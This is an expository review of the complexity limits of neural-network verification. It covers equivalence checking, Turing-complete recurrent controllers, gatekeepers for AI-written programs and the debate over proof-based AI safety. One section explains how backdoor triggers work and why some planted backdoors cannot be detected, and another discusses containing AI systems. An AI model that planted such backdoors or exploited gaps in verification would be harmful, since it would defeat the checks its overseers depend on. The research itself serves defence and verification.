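Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, show that deciding whether two ReLU networks are exactly equivalent is easy if they have one hidden layer and coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers greater than one. With one hidden layer, a program can check equivalence by subtracting one network from the other. Each neuron bends the output along one straight boundary, and only neurons with the same boundary can cancel that bend. In ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for instance, the bends at x = 0 cancel and leave x. The program groups the neurons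 by boundary and checks that the bends in each group cancel. If they do, the difference is linear, and testing it at n + 1 suitably chosen points, where n is the number of inputs, shows whether it is zero everywhere.

Stargalla and colleagues prove hardness with only two hidden layers by using a slightly different network. It subtracts from its output a penalty equal to the sum of each input's distance from 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, so the output can be positive only very close to a combination of zeros and ones that satisfies the formula.

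Verification can still be hard in the worst case after a policy is distilled into a narrower student. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that deciding whether any input in a given region can produce an output in a forbidden region is NP-complete, even for networks with at most four neurons per layer.

### What the hardness results leave open

Hardness theorems describe the worst-case pairs of networks. Teuber and colleagues agree with earlier researchers that an exact method usually has to examine far fewer pieces than the exponential worst case. Every proof VeryDiff has completed solves an instance of a coNP-complete problem.

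Hard cases can persist even when a small random error is added to every weight in a network. Wurm describes a 2026 result by Soltanalian that, under standard assumptions, no exact verifier is fast on average for these perturbed networks. But the proof starts from networks designed to be hard to verify. Engineers instead verify networks that they trained for a task, and they can also train them to be easier to verify, as Fan and colleagues did with their car controller.

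An equivalence checker can also test whether a network's outputs reveal anything about its secret inputs. Wurm makes two copies of the network, gives both the same public inputs but different secret ones, and checks whether their outputs always agree. A trained network will usually fail this test because the outputs differ slightly. Engineers can instead check the two copies for ε-equivalence, provided that an observer cannot measure differences smaller than ε.

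### Looking for hidden triggers

A network with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular pattern of pixels, and then gives the answer an attacker chose. Finding out whether a trigger exists is harder than checking equivalence because a verifier has to search through the possible triggers and, for each one, search for an input that contains it but doesn't get the attacker's answer. If the trigger covers nine pixels, each black or white, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. For 100 pixels, there are about 10³⁰.

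Wurm proves that this problem is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP and coNP. Unless those levels are the same, which few computer scientists expect, engineers cannot always replace the search over patterns with a manageable number of calls to an ordinary verifier.

The theorem assumes that each pixel of the trigger takes one of a fixed list of values. The proof fails if the values can vary continuously, because an input of exactly 0.5 makes both "a" and "not a" false. Wurm suggests that this may also explain why search tools that treat pixels as continuous sometimes report triggers that nobody planted. Nobody knows whether the continuous version is equally hard. The definition also covers only triggers that work on every input, so it excludes a backdoor that works on 99% of images.

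Someone with a trusted source can avoid searching the copy for triggers. If the source has no trigger, and a verifier proves that the copy always chooses the same answer as the source (top-1 equivalence), then the copy has no trigger either. The proof must cover odd-looking inputs as well as normal ones, since an attacker can choose any pattern as a trigger.

Wurm also summarises a 2022 result by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, who showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. An efficient checker that never approves a backdoored network must therefore also reject almost every honestly trained network of the same kind, because otherwise its verdicts could be used to detect the backdoor. A company has to rely on knowing who trained these networks and how.

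### Proving every possible rounding safe

Engineers might want to prove that every copy whose weights stay within some tolerance of the source's is safe, rather than check a single quantised copy. The proof would then cover any quantisation within that tolerance, as well as small faults in the chip's memory.

Wurm shows that verification becomes a harder kind of problem when the weights can vary. With fixed weights, a neuron multiplies each unknown input by a known number. If the weights can vary, it multiplies two unknowns, and a network with several layers can represent complicated systems of equations. In networks without ReLUs, all the usual verification questions are easy with fixed weights. With varying weights, deciding whether some permitted combination leads to an unsafe output is as hard as deciding whether any given system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers.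 A tighter tolerance does not make the problem easier.

Wurm's proof relies on the network using some weights in two places, as image networks routinely do. It is not known whether the problem is as hard when every weight appears only once. Approximate methods such as interval arithmetic can still prove that a particular network is safe for all permitted weights, although they will fail to prove this for some networks that are safe. Alternatively, engineers can quantise first and check the one copy they intend to use, as in translation validation.

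### Running without a time limit

Bournez and colleagues also study a simple version of a controller that acts repeatedly. Their network takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs four new ones, which become its next input. They prove that such networks are Turing complete. For any computer program, one can build such a network, with at most four neurons per layer, that runs the program step by step.

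The network stores the program's memory in the digits of a number. For example, it represents the bits 1, 0, 1 by the digits 3, 1, 3 in base 4:

3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375

Multiplying by 4 gives 3.4375. The whole part, 3, gives the first bit, and the remainder, 0.4375, stores the other two. Using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves a gap between numbers whose first bit is 0 and those whose first bit is 1. The network needs this gap because its output cannot jump between values. Most numbers between 0 and 1 contain other digits and do not represent any memory. One of the four numbers therefore serves as a flag that rises above zero and stays there if the network ever reads an invalid digit.

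The verification question is whether some starting point in one region can lead to a point in another region, such as a set of unsafe states. The answer depends on the time limit:

| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Small (at most about as large as the length of the question) | NP-complete |
| Any number written in ordinary digits | NEXP-complete |
| None | Undecidable |

The second row is harder because a short question can be about a very long run. A limit of a billion steps takes only ten digits to write. NEXP-complete problems provably cannot be solved in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the question. No method can answer every question in the last row, because such a method could also determine whether any given program eventually stops, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

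A real chip cannot run such a network for long. Every step that reads a digit multiplies small differences by 4, which uses up one base-4 digit of precision, so the 24 binary digits of a 32-bit number are enough for about 12 such steps. On a chip the question is also decidable in principle, because four 32-bit numbers have at most 2¹²⁸ combinations and the network must eventually repeat one, but there are far too many combinations to check one by one.

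Bournez and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that the two harder rows do not apply to networks that never increase the distance between two inputs. They also leave open whether their results extend to transformers.

Proofs about particular networks are still possible, even though undecidability rules out a single method for all networks. Zhu and colleagues found invariants that hold for runs of any length, and the proofs by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer for two collision-avoidance networks also cover runs of any length.

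### Programs that no rulebook can clear

The same limit applies to ordinary programs, including those that an AI agent writes and submits for approval. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a hypothetical gatekeeper who may let a program run only if some finite, checkable evidence shows that it will never open a safe. One of the programs searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. It did not open the safe in tests of up to a million steps.

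No set of rules can cover all such cases. Suppose a program contains a copy of the gatekeeper's rules, searches for evidence of its own safety that the rules would accept, and opens the safe if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the program would open the safe, and the rules would have approved an unsafe program. So reliable rules never accept evidence for this program. Its search therefore fails and it never opens the safe, which makes it a safe program that the rules can't approve. Adding a rule for it doesn't help, because someone can write another program that contains the extended rules.

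By contrast, watching an unsafe program for long enough will show that it is unsafe. Pérez-Acle shows that for some requirements, such as that every customer must eventually get an answer, no finite period of watching can prove that a program meets the requirement or violates it. A time limit makes every question decidable, but for some programs, a checker that is always right must take about as long as running them to the limit.

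*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a related limit from the amount of information in individual cases. More computing power does not remove this limit.

Alfonseca and colleagues used reasoning similar to that behind these theorems to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. Popular summaries took this to mean that nobody can design complex AI without unintended consequences. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, disputes that reading and notes that if it were right, the established field of formal verification would be pointless too.

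A gatekeeper can avoid judging every possible program by approving only those that come with a proof and rejecting the rest. Pérez-Acle describes when a checkable list can include everything the gatekeeper must allow and nothing it must refuse. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, cases like the self-referring one arose mainly when someone constructed them deliberately. A verified compiler avoids the problem differently, because it never has to decide whether the source program is safe.

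### Requirements nobody can write down

Faster verifiers would not help with a requirement that has no exact definition. The 10-volt rule is a condition on one number, but whether an answer is honest depends on the facts and on what information the model had, as well as on the text. Harm also depends on who receives the answer and what they do with it. A description of how a lock works might help its owner or a burglar, and several harmless answers may add up to a dangerous set of instructions.

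Engineers can get an exact condition by using a second network as a judge and requiring its harm score to stay below 0.5 for every answer. But proving this would show only that the scores stay below 0.5, not that the answers are harmless, and Kaya's hand-labelled answers showed how much harm a judge can miss.

Engineers also need to define the inputs that the requirement covers. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a network need not behave in any particular way on inputs it will never receive, such as an image of random dots. But usually nobody has a precise definition of the inputs it will receive. Engineers usually substitute a set of small regions around the training examples, which leaves out any new situation that differs too much from those examples.

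Even clearly defined requirements can be awkward to express. The standard language for giving requirements to network verifiers, VNN-LIB, had no formal semantics when Cordeiro and colleagues reviewed it in 2025. One line of mathematics about robustness to small changes in an image took a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. The language could refer to only one network at a time, so stating that a copy matches its source required extra tools.

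Requiring equivalence to a trusted source avoids much of this difficulty. Teuber and colleagues call equivalence comparatively easy to formalise, because engineers can require two networks to agree without defining a good answer. If the target were exactly equivalent to its source, the results of the source's tests and years of ordinary use would also apply to the target, and neither needs a formal requirement. But the target would also have every fault that the tests missed, as a perfect copy of the collision-avoidance tables would have.

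AI can help write specifications, but the results so far are mixed. *Specula* (2026) describes coding agents that write formal models of existing software, so that a program can check the models for errors. Such agents have captured essential behaviour and reproduced known bugs in five real systems. But their models often leave out important behaviour, include states that the system never reaches, or copy a textbook version of a protocol when the software deliberately departs from it. We may learn little about the software from a correct proof about such a model.

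### The dispute over proof for AI safety

Researchers disagree about how far proof can go towards making powerful AI safe. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that building systems that provably meet human requirements is the only path to guaranteed control. They expected AI to find the proofs and to help people extract readable programs from trained networks, as MIPS has done for small networks. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues described a general design with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in the model.

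The sceptics mainly doubt the first two parts. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the current state of the world accurately enough to derive strong guarantees about an AI system's effects. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that one kind of proposal would require a thousand years' progress in microbiology, since biologists do not know what much of our RNA does. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Developers who built only verified tools instead of generally capable AI would also fall behind their competitors.

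Whether a requirement can be proved depends largely on how much it involves the world outside the software. A proof that a motor controller never commands more than 10 volts needs no model of the world. A proof that the motor never overheats needs a model of its temperature, which engineers can write and test. A proof that an AI system's advice never harms anyone would need a model of the people who follow it, and nobody knows how to write one.

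Recent progress in automated proof therefore mainly strengthens the case for proof at the software end of this range. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for AI security, says that formal verification cannot remove every risk but can secure a large share of the vulnerable components. It predicts that coding agents will make verification practical for much more of the software that trains and runs AI. Verified software would help contain an AI system that attacks its surroundings, even if nobody could prove anything about the system's weights.

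Omohundro accepts that few engineers use formal methods today but expects this to change as AI systems become more mathematically sophisticated and their operators face more powerful adversaries.

Adam Chlipala, who helped prove that a compiler can preserve secrecy, wants to test the idea on a smaller problem, building a verified compiler that repeatedly improves itself. Compilers suit this test because they already compile their own source code and because researchers can define exactly what a correct compiler does.

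The basic argument is an induction. Suppose someone has proved that compiler C₀ always produces code that behaves like its source. If C₀ compiles its own source code, the theorem applies to the result, so the compiler it produces, C₁, behaves as that source code specifies and is also correct. The same holds for C₂, C₃ and every later version. CakeML, a verified compiler for a language related to ML, compiles itself this way. CompCert cannot, because it accepts programs in C but is written in the language of the proof assistant Rocq.

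Chlipala also wants the compiler to search through many alternative programs in parallel, as developers do when they look for faster ways to run AI models. The proof would have to cover secrecy and timing as well as correct results. Chlipala suggests building on the earlier remedy for secrecy, in which the compiler commits to one safe behaviour before it has access to any secret.

In 1984, Ken Thompson showed the danger of leaving such a loop unverified. He described how a compiler could insert a backdoor into other programs and into every later version of itself, without the backdoor appearing in anyone's source code.

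This challenge would test whether a proof still holds after many rounds of self-improvement, but only in a field that has an exact definition of correctness. There is no such definition for a series of distilled language models, and approximate agreement between each model and the next would not support a proof by induction over the series.

People who favour proof have reasonable answers to several of the objections. Hard cases for verifiers are often artificial. Engineers can also design a target that is easy to verify, such as a decision tree, or put a small verified guard around a network that is hard to verify.

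They can also limit the situations in which a system operates, but something then has to enforce the limit. Bak and Tran's proof for fast drones, for instance, no longer applies once the drone slows down.
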